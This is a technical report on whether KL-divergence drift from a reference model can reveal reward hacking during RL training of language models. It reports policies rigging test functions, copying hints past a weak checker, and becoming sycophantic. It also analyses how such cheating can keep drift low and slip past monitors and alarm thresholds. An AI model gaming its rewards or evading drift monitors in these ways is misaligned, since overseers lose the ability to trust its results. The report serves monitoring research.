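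The instant-exit reward shows why a large drift reading may come from collapse rather than from the exploit itself. The starting Qwen3-1.7B model already wrote programs that finished within 3 milliseconds 64% of the time. If that rate were the same for every problem, a policy could earn the reward every time by writing only the starting model's fast programs. Its reverse KL would be log(1/0.64), or about 0.45 nats for the whole response. The trained model drifted by 1.11 nats per token, far more than the reward required. A policy that learned the same exploit without collapsing could have been much harder to detect from its drift.

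### Measured lead times

The table combines the tests above with two entropy studies from earlier, in which damage means a fall in test results.

| Signal | Time of the signal | Time of the damage | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL in image generation, Ba and colleagues | Step 200 | Step 200 | None visible with checks every 100 steps |
| Entropy down by half, Aphale and Liu | Step 150 | After step 50 | None, up to 100 steps late |
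| Growth in entropy patterns, Zhang and colleagues | With the damage or later | Varied by run | None visible with checks every 5 steps |
| KL in repetition hacking, Verma | Steps 50 to 150 | Steps 50 to 150 | Unknown |
| KL in reference drift, Verma | Steps 100 to 300 | Steps 100 to 300 | Unknown |

None of these rows shows a positive lead time. Miao and colleagues' successful early stopping is still the best indirect evidence for one, though the lead time in that case is unknown.

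The more successful warnings came before the main run. Li and colleagues used trial runs to identify which reward to trust, and *SimHack* forecast when known hacks would begin. Aphale and Liu's entropy check on starting checkpoints also came early but was less reliable. Developers with the resources for such checks can act on the results before the main run starts.

The *SimHack* dataset could support a much better test of drift during training. It contains the response text at every step and labels for the hacks, and the researchers plan to release it. Anyone with the starting model could compute the perplexity of that text and compare when it changes with when hacking begins, across hundreds of runs. However, most of the runs used a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), which may have slightly reduced the drift.

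## Reward hacking that causes little drift

A policy can cheat on every response and still stay close to its reference model if the reference model already cheated sometimes. Gao and colleagues warned that a small, targeted change can alter behavior while adding little KL, and learning to cheat more often can be such a change.

### The cost of cheating in nats

Suppose the reference model cheats on 1% of its responses, and training changes only how often the policy cheats. The cheats and the honest answers themselves read just as they did before. If the policy cheats with probability p, its reverse KL is

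p × log(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / 0.99)

| Policy's cheating rate | KL per response (nats) | KL per token in 1,000-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.00014 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 0.0046 |

The last row, log 100, is the most drift that this cheat can add. A harmless change of style, such as a shift toward shorter sentences, might add 0.02 nats per token, or 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is more than four times the drift from constant cheating. The early rows matter most for a warning, but they show the least drift. A policy that cheats ten times as often as its reference model has moved by only 0.14 nats.

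Rarer cheats cause more drift, but the drift grows slowly. Each tenfold drop in the reference model's cheating rate adds 2.3 nats to the drift caused by cheating in every response, so a cheat that appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses causes 13.8 nats of drift.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists a KL above 15 among its signs of reward hacking and recommends a penalty that adjusts to keep KL near 6. If these figures are totals per response, a policy that always cheats can stay below both when the reference model cheats in 1% of responses. Cheating alone could push KL above 15 only if the reference model cheated less than once in about 3.3 million responses. The guide's other signs include a rising reward with a flat win rate, and exploits that a person finds by reading high-reward responses. Both are more likely to catch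 this policy.

A developer might also ask how low the divergence must be to rule out much new cheating. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, answer this with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

change in cheating rate ≤ √(KL / 2)

KL here is the total per response. The inequality rules out a rise in cheating of more than 10 percentage points only if KL stays below 0.02 nats, which the style change above reaches in a single token. At 2 nats the limit on the rise is 100 points, so the inequality rules out nothing. A low KL guarantees that cheating has risen little only when the KL is so low that the policy could hardly have learned anything.

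### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In the example above, a cheat adds a fixed number of nats to the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with some rewards, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL shrinks toward zero. The result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls.

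In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls at least as fast as some exponential as the value grows. Human height is an example, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is an example, since a few people have many thousands of times the average.

The proof constructs a policy that rarely gets extremely high rewards. This policy raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t and keeps the relative probabilities of responses on each side of the threshold unchanged. The responses above the threshold contribute at least c to the average reward, because each gets more than t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. When the reward distribution has heavy tails, that logarithm grows more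 slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

Suppose, for example, that the reference model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. Its average reward is then 1.5. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold t | Reference model's chance of exceeding t | Policy's chance | KL (nats) | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 16.3 |
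| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 16.5 |

Every policy in the table has an average reward about eleven times the reference model's. A larger c raises the average further, and a higher threshold then brings the KL back down. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, true quality may not rise at all.

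KL does protect against this when rewards are light-tailed. Any given KL then allows only a limited gain in average reward, and the limit shrinks to zero as the KL does. If rewards follow a bell curve, a KL of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the policy in the third row of the table gains about 17 at the same KL. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true quality without limit, so that policy does not over-optimize in the long run.

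Independence between error and quality is a strong condition. If only responses of middling quality have errors, the highest scores go to middling responses with large errors. Strong optimization then produces middling responses, even though every error is light-tailed.

To see which case applied, Kwa and colleagues scored random token sequences with two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distributions of scores looked like bell curves, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly. Making the best text they found 1% of a model's responses would have added about 13 nats of drift and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

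So these models showed no sign of the dangerous case, though no search can cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training is unlikely to find a response that the reference model writes once in a trillion tries, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They attribute the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality, not to heavy tails. The theorem is a more serious warning for rewards with no upper limit, such as a trading agent's profits, and it can't apply to a checker that returns only 0 or 1.

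Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL keeps the reward bounded for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments, Rényi penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm, so rare but enormous ratios dominate the order-2 divergence. In the table above, it would rise from 9.2 to 18.4 nats while the KL fell almost to zero.

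As a gauge, it can miss the responses that matter. In the third row, these make up one in 1,000, so a batch of 512 has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

### Why correct answers and accepted cheats rise together

With a checker, the difficulty is that a correct answer and an accepted cheat earn the same reward. The effect on the policy follows from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty:

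policy(y) = Q(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Take a correct answer a and an accepted cheat b, both with a reward of 1. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the exponential and Z, which leaves

policy(a) / policy(b) = Q(a) / Q(b)

Training multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and cheats by the same factor. If the reference model wrote ten correct answers for every cheat, the best policy does too, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this as filtering, in which the policy drops rejected responses and keeps the accepted ones in their old proportions.

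The result complicates monitoring, as an example with two problems shows. The penalty in this example is so weak that the best policy produces almost only accepted responses.

| | Reference: correct | Reference: cheats | Best policy: correct | Best policy: cheats | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 4.5 |
| Problem B | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% | 4.5 |

The policy has learned to solve problem A and to cheat on problem B, but its divergence from the reference model is the same on both. The divergence depends only on how often the checker accepted the reference model's responses, regardless of why it accepted them.

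Moya and colleagues extend this to every monitor that uses only the training record, which includes the prompts, responses, verdicts, weights, probabilities and gradients. They compare a world where every response the checker accepts is correct with one where the same checker accepts some cheats. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it runs identically in both worlds and leaves the same record. Any such monitor must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. The result applies to KL, perplexity, entropy and the energy loss inside the policy, since all are functions of that record.

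Although this rules out a guarantee, some monitors may still be useful. A developer who knows that no honest solution rewrites the test function can rule out one of the two worlds. Drift may also accompany cheating in practice, as it did in several of the collapses described earlier. But that association would depend on the particular reward and model, so a developer would have to establish it by experiment.

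### Where training departs from the formula

Real training takes many small steps and may never reach the best policy in the formula. A small example from Moya and colleagues has one prompt and three responses: a correct answer, a cheat and a rejected answer. Without a KL penalty, the odds of the cheat against the correct answer grow whenever the cheat is more common, because the policy samples and reinforces it more often. The next table follows their equations from a made-up starting point.

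| Correct | Cheat | Rejected | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 0 |
| 17% | 60% | 23% | 0.49 |
| 13% | 80% | 7% | 0.99 |
| 4% | 96% | 0.3% | 1.45 |

This is a small example of over-optimization. The acceptance rate rises throughout, while the share of correct answers rises at first and then falls to less than half its starting value. Filtering would have kept one correct answer for every two cheats. The whole decline happens within 1.5 nats of drift, which is less than the harmless style change would add in 100 tokens.

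A real language model behaved similarly. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could cheat by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% cheats and 40% answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the checker had instead been used to filter the responses of the model before GRPO, about half of the accepted responses would have been correct.

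The paper gives no divergence for this run. If the model started with the proportions in its examples, the change in proportions alone accounts for about 1.1 nats of divergence per response. A policy that switched the other way, from cheats to correct answers, would have the same 1.1 nats.

Departures from filtering can also reduce cheating. Li, Pandey and Chen studied a transformer small enough for them to compute every probability exactly. Its task was single-digit multiplication, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate constant.

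All the problems train the same weights, so when one problem's checker accepts or rejects a wrong answer, that answer becomes more or less likely on every problem. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem's checker accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 accepted the same one, the figure was 16%, but runs varied so much that it may not have changed at all. With GRPO, however, it rose by 66 percentage points. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

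In this experiment, when each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong KL penalty kept the policy closer to the reference model, yet the policy cheated more. This is a counterexample to treating low divergence as a sign of health. The penalty, with a coefficient of 0.3, returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The network had only about 100,000 parameters, the researchers planted the wrong answers in advance, and the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate. Still, the mechanism suggests that cheats that work on many problems are more worrying than cheats that work on one. A rigged test function works on almost every coding problem, so training on few problems would discourage it, whereas exploiting a gap in one problem's tests works only on that problem. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this difference may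 explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies cheating, but they have not tested the idea on larger models.

The reference model's own cheating rate matters in both the formula and the experiments, and developers can lower it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed the cheats from the examples used to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before reinforcement learning, and cheating then stayed near zero for the whole run. Filtering the examples should also make cheating easier to detect, because a cheat that starts out rarer moves the policy more nats away from the reference model if the policy does learn it.

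### Sentences and plans

Informally, the worry is that a KL penalty constrains the policy's sentences more than its plans. A strong penalty keeps the text natural, but the policy can still write fluent paragraphs that lead up to an obvious cheat.

The chain rule from earlier shows how reward hacking could cause little drift. Suppose a model decides at one token whether to solve a problem or rig its tests, and the reference model rigs them 1% of the time. A policy that always rigs them adds 4.6 nats of drift at that token. The next 1,000 tokens, which carry out the plan, can add none, because the reference model would have continued in the same way after the same decision. By contrast, a new habit of wording adds a little drift in every sentence.

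Measurements of ordinary training are consistent with this. *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The two models' predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of token positions, even though training had no KL penalty. With a more conservative training method, the figure was above 98%. Replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation gave it most of the improvement, and a similarly small number of replacements in the other direction erased the improvement. Verma also found that 5% of tokens in mathematics text accounted for half of the change, mostly where the original model's next-token predictions had been uncertain.

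A few decisions that add little KL can therefore change the outcome of a long response. However, both experiments concerned better reasoning, and neither measured reward hacking. KL also penalizes plans as well as sentences, according to how rarely the reference model would have chosen them. A plan that the reference model adopts once in a billion responses adds 20.7 nats, however natural its sentences are. KL is a weak safeguard against plans that the reference model is already fairly likely to choose.

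### What OpenAI's testers noticed

Flattery closely resembles normal assistant behavior, since helpful assistants often agree with people. OpenAI believes that the changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the training run looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

Before each launch, expert testers spend time with the new version in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them were worried about this version's change in tone and style, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

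OpenAI published no divergence figures for the update, so outsiders can't tell whether drift would have stood out. The drift could have been too small to notice. Suppose a model used to endorse users' bad ideas 20% of the time and now endorses them 80% of the time, with no other change. The divergence is 0.83 nats in conversations about bad ideas, but if those are 5% of all conversations, the average is 0.04 nats.

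The episode also gives some support for watching drift. The testers were in effect comparing the new model with their memory of the old one, and they noticed a difference before anyone had shown harm. They also described what had changed, which a KL chart does not show.

### Looking at drift by prompt and by token

Many of the objections to KL apply to averaging it. Reverse KL increases when a model shows rare new behavior, as the two-bell-curve example showed, and a developer can look for that increase where the behavior occurs.

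Suppose that 2% of training prompts have a checker the policy can fool, and that training raises the rate at which it does so on those prompts from 1% to 100%. The cheating adds 4.6 nats of drift per response on the affected prompts, but only 0.09 nats averaged over all prompts. Even 4.6 nats may be hard to see against 20 nats of stylistic drift, so cheating was easier to detect in the isolated trial runs described earlier, which each used a single reward.

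Measuring the divergence at each token gives a much clearer signal. If the policy cheats half the time and a single token determines whether it cheats, the divergence at that position is 1.6 nats, 80 times the background of 0.02 nats. The improved estimate described earlier, which uses every token in the vocabulary, shows this spike even in responses where the policy did not cheat.

The sign of the log-ratio is worth keeping. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the signed log-ratio separated a trained model's text from the original model's, while entropy and divergence, which have no sign, did not. Using it to choose which tokens to substitute also recovered the trained model's accuracy with the fewest substitutions. A program could list the decisions that the policy has made much more likely, group those that recur across many responses, and give the list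 to a person to read.

Many entries on the list would be harmless, because learning to reason better also changes a few decisions sharply. In *Sparse but Critical*, the tokens at high-divergence positions included common function words such as "the", so the token alone rarely explains the change. The method is also weaker early on, because when the cheating rate has risen from 1% to 5%, the divergence at the deciding token is 0.04 nats, only twice the background. A habit such as flattery may have no deciding token.

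Even a perfect breakdown of drift by problem would show the same 4.5 nats for problem A, which the policy learned to solve, and problem B, where it learned to cheat. Someone has to judge the responses to tell the two cases apart. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust the training. The share of correct answers on test prompts rose from 2.2% to 95.2%.

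## Harmless drift, false alarms and where to set the threshold

A policy that has learned to solve a problem can drift as far from the reference model as one that has learned to cheat on it, so a drift alarm has to allow for the drift that ordinary learning causes. If the threshold is too low, the alarm goes off in so many healthy runs that people stop responding to it.

### Why successful training causes drift

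The harder a task is for the starting model, the further the model must drift to succeed every time. Among policies that always succeed at a task with a pass-or-fail reward, the one closest to the starting model produces only that model's successful responses, in the same relative proportions (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025, *RL's Razor*). Its reverse KL from the starting model is log(1/p), where p is the starting model's success rate. A model that starts with a 20% success rate must therefore drift by at least 1.6 nats per response to succeed every time, and one that starts at 0.1% by at least 6.9 nats.

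Real runs drift much further. In the mathematics experiments by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B drifted by 1.01 nats per token in a healthy trial run. The starting model's responses averaged close to the 512-token limit, so many were probably cut off before giving an answer. In the longer main run, training on correctness alone taught the model to finish in time, which was a large but useful change. The average response fell to 310 tokens, and the share of problems solved within four attempts rose from 7.6% to 63.4%.

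Drift also grows with response length. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) points out that small differences per token add up over a reasoning trace, even if the model would still draw the same answer from the same trace. The paper's hypothesis is that such broad shifts can alter behavior that matters for trust, so this drift may not be harmless.

*Sparse but Critical* found that divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end. The paper links the early peak to choosing an approach, and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. With a tighter limit on each training update, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger. An alarm based on the most-changed token could therefore go off because a developer had tightened this limit.

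Rising divergence is normal. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a training run of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with a checkable reward and no KL penalty. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert calls a healthy shape.

### Why many recipes dropped the KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models have largely accepted this drift. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open training recipe, removed the KL penalty, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that the penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy near the text on which the reward model is reliable. If a program checks the answers instead of a reward model, the penalty no longer serves that purpose, and dropping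 it saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

Recipes for tool-using agents have also dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, omits it because a small penalty lowered the reward, although it made collapses less severe.

The penalty still helps in some setups. *APO* (2025) trained models to reason about images with and without a penalty. The model without one learned faster, but its reasoning scores later began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model also did better on general benchmarks throughout. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented it.

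The training library TRL logs GRPO's divergence from the reference model only when the penalty coefficient is above zero, as von Csefalvay (2025) notes in *The post-training instrument cluster*. A developer who drops the penalty but still wants to monitor drift has to keep a reference model and compute the divergence separately, perhaps only every 20 steps to save time.

### Drift and forgetting

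Drift can do damage unrelated to cheating. For example, a model may forget abilities it had before training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

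To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a task small enough that they could train a network on it to completion many times. The network sees a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so many different policies are perfect. They measured forgetting as the loss of the network's earlier ability to recognize pictures of clothing. The forward KL from the starting network, measured only on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and reverse KL accounted for 93%. Changes in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in the activations for 52% to 55%. In the language models, forward KL accounted for 71%.

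They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own samples, which favors solutions close to the starting point. To test this, they calculated the training labels that give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. A network trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the amount of drift mattered more than the algorithm, at least in the small network.

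Other studies found a weaker relationship:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. That accounts for only about 27% of the variation.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset. On another, more drift often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation came from only six models.
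- Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, from medical questions to financial charts. Ordinary reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent it, and it made the models worse at learning new tasks.

Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty measures drift on the wrong prompts. Forgetting depends on how behavior changes on the old tasks, and drift on the new task is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar. They prove a limit on the damage:

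fall in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × K / 2)

Here B is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, H is the maximum response length, and K is the forward KL per token on the old task. If rewards are 0 or 1 and responses are at most 500 tokens long, a K of 0.001 guarantees only that the success rate falls by no more than 50 percentage points. A developer who still has the old prompts would learn more by running the old benchmark.

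These results mean that a high drift reading may deserve attention even in a run without reward hacking. But forgetting and reward hacking need different checks, since a policy can exploit the reward on its new task without forgetting old ones.

### A penalty that stopped the cheating and most of the learning

Low drift isn't always a good sign either. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. Their grader had the same run_tests() loophole as *SimHack*'s, but they counted a response as a hack only if it both rigged this function and gave a wrong solution.

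Training used a system prompt that gives the model the role of a programmer, and the tests used this prompt and three others. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, training prompt | Average accuracy, four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 38.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.0 | 40.7 | 40.3 |
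| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 0.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |

The ordinary penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, eliminated the hacking. But accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. The evidence that it prevented useful change is weaker than the evidence that it prevented hacking, because accuracy without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.3 points under the training prompt and was no higher than the untrained model's with no system prompt.

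In the last row of the table, the policy trains under the programmer prompt, but the penalty applies only to what it writes with no system prompt. This more targeted penalty left room for accuracy to rise and still almost eliminated the hacking. So the choice of prompt for measuring drift can matter as much as the amount of drift the penalty allows.

A penalty can also be too weak or too strong. When Li and colleagues added a brevity reward to correctness, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 was too weak to stop the policy from collapsing into bare guesses, while a coefficient of 1 was so strong that the policy learned almost nothing. The general reason, according to Moya and colleagues, is that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. Sullivan and Koller prove that any finite limit on drift lowers the best possible reward, which suggests a similar trade-off.

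### How a penalty weakens the gauge

As noted earlier, a low divergence in a penalized run may reflect the penalty and not the policy's health. The problem is clearest in the first RLHF experiments on language models, which adjusted the penalty automatically. As Lambert describes it, the program chose a target divergence and updated the coefficient β by

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

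new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy finds an exploit that pushes the divergence to 9. The error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2% per update and doubles in 35 updates. The growing penalty pulls the divergence back toward 6. Runs with different random seeds end up with about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare but makes the divergence nearly useless for telling a healthy run from a bad one.

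When a controller adjusts the penalty coefficient β to hold drift at 6 nats, the information lost from the drift measurement may reappear in β. A policy that has found a rewarding exploit needs a stronger penalty to stay at 6 nats, so a developer using such a controller should plot β as well as drift.

With any penalty, monitoring drift is more informative if the developer measures something the penalty doesn't cover. For example, a developer who penalizes drift under the default prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did, could monitor drift under the training prompt. This is only a partial solution because drift under one prompt is related to drift under the other.

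### Spotting a new behavior on top of ordinary drift

Li and colleagues calculated how well KL could reveal an invented behavior when harmless drift also occurs. They extended the earlier example with two bell curves, in which training moves 5% of the probability to a new curve centered at 6, so that training also moves the main curve by a harmless distance δ.

They estimated each divergence from 2,048 samples, with and without the new curve. The z-score is the increase caused by the new curve divided by the standard error of the estimate.

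| Harmless shift δ | Forward KL without → with | z-score | Reverse KL without → with | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.043 → 0.094 | 7.8 | 0.043 → 0.745 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 → 0.171 | 4.7 | 0.120 → 0.819 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 0.477 → 0.528 | 2.4 | 0.477 → 1.161 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 → 2.051 | 1.2 | 2.000 → 2.624 | 14 |

The harmless shift adds about δ²/2 nats to both the forward and the reverse KL. The new behavior still barely raises the forward KL but adds 0.6 to 0.7 nats to the reverse KL. A larger harmless shift also makes both estimates noisier, and the noise soon hides the small increase in the forward KL.

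They then tried many combinations of harmless shift and share of new behavior, and counted the new behavior as detected when the z-score was at least 5. Forward KL detected it in 22% of the combinations and reverse KL in 63%. These percentages depend on the range of combinations they tried, so they aren't detection rates for real runs.

The calculation also overstates how well both signals would work in practice, because it compares each reading with the exact divergence that the harmless shift alone would cause, which a real developer doesn't know. A reverse KL of 1.161 could come from a harmless shift of 1.0 plus a new behavior, or from a harmless shift of 1.52 alone.

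Subtracting the forward KL from the reverse KL could help, because a harmless shift adds the same amount to both. In the table, the difference stays between 0.57 and 0.65 nats when the new behavior is present and is zero otherwise. But Li and colleagues note that a change in entropy would also make the two KLs differ, and reinforcement learning often changes entropy. In their trial runs with Qwen3-4B, the difference was nearly the same for the healthy mathematics run (0.33 nats per token) as for the two exploitable programming rewards (0.31 and 0.32).

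### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time if reward hacking is uncommon. Suppose that 10% of runs hack their reward, and that the alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and in 20% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

- 100 runs hack the reward, and the alarm goes off in 90 of them.
- 900 runs are clean, and the alarm goes off in 180 of them.

Only 90 of the 270 alarms, or one in three, are correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 10 of the 730 runs without one are hacking.

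The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common hacking is and on the false-alarm rate. The next table holds the detection rate at 90%.

| Runs that hack | Clean runs with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 20% | 82% |

A developer testing a new reward with known weaknesses may be in the last row, while one repeating an established recipe may be in the first. The developer testing the new reward should therefore be more suspicious of the same reading.

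If one alarm in three is correct, an automatic rollback interrupts two healthy runs for every bad one it catches. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad run continue does more than twice as much harm as interrupting a healthy one. Looking at some samples first is usually better because it disrupts training far less than a rollback.

### Checking at every step

A monitoring program that tests the divergence at every training step risks a false alarm each time. One common rule raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above average. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of this is 0.00135 per reading, which means a false alarm about every 740 readings on average. For a rule that also flags readings equally far below average, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide to statistical quality control, gives an average of 370 readings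 between false alarms.

Over 1,000 readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000 = 0.74

So a rule that seems very strict gives a false alarm in about 74% of healthy 1,000-step runs. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole run would take a threshold of about 3.9 sigma. Watching several signals makes false alarms more likely. With six independent signals, each tested by the original rule, at least one false alarm is almost certain.

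Real divergence readings aren't independent, because the policy changes only a little between steps. High readings tend to follow one another, so false alarms cluster, and the 74% figure is only a rough guide.

A developer can avoid these assumptions by setting the threshold from whole runs. The developer records the highest z-score reached in each of 20 clean runs of the same recipe, then sets the threshold at the largest of the 20. If the next clean run is like the others, the chance that it exceeds this threshold is 1 in 21. The method accounts for repeated checks and clusters, but few developers have 20 comparable runs that they know to be clean.

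### A real three-sigma rule

The monitoring tool rlwatch uses a rule of this kind. By default, after 20 warm-up steps, it compares each divergence reading with the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 steps. It issues a warning at three standard deviations above the mean and a critical alert at 4.5 (rlwatch documentation, *KL divergence explosion*).

This rule misses a steady rise. Suppose the divergence increases by the same amount a at every step, with no noise. Over the last 100 steps, the mean lies 49.5 steps behind the current reading, so the current reading is 49.5a above it. The standard deviation of 100 evenly spaced numbers is 28.9 times their spacing, or 28.9a. The z-score is therefore

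49.5a / 28.9a = 1.7

The slope a cancels out, so the z-score stays at 1.7 for any steady rise, whether the divergence reaches 10 nats or 10,000. Measurement noise lowers the average z-score below 1.7, although an unusually noisy reading could still exceed the threshold.

Faster growth raises the z-score only modestly. If the divergence grows from zero in proportion to the k-th power of the number of steps, the z-score is about √(2k + 1) while the window still covers the whole run. Gao and colleagues found that unpenalized divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which gives a z-score of 2.2. The divergence would have to grow faster than the fourth power for the z-score to exceed three. Later in the run, the curve inside the window is straighter and the z-score falls back toward 1.7.

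The rule does catch a sudden jump in divergence, but only briefly. If the divergence stays at the new level, the high readings soon become part of the average. After ten steps, they fill a tenth of the window, the z-score is down to three, and the test stops raising an alarm, even though the policy has not moved back toward the reference model.

*KL divergence explosion* acknowledges that the rolling average can follow a slow drift without triggering an alert, and rlwatch offers an alternative that freezes the average and standard deviation once the window first fills. This alternative misses fewer slow drifts but raises more false alarms. If the divergence rises steadily from the first step, the frozen test goes off at step 138 whatever the slope, so a healthy run with a steady rise would trigger it too.

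### Comparing threshold rules

A fixed threshold is the simplest rule. The sample code by von Csefalvay prints a warning when the divergence exceeds 0.5. If that is a total per response, raising a policy's success rate on a problem from 20% to 80% is enough to cross it, because that adds 0.83 nats. If it is per token, both of Qwen3-4B's healthy mathematics trials would have crossed it too. A fixed threshold is reasonable only when it comes from earlier runs of the same recipe, with divergence measured the same way.

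A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes. It keeps a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (S + z − k)

Here z is the current reading's distance above the baseline in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the test needs about 10 readings on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, according to SigmaXL. A three-sigma test on single readings needs about 44. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends the method for gradual drift.

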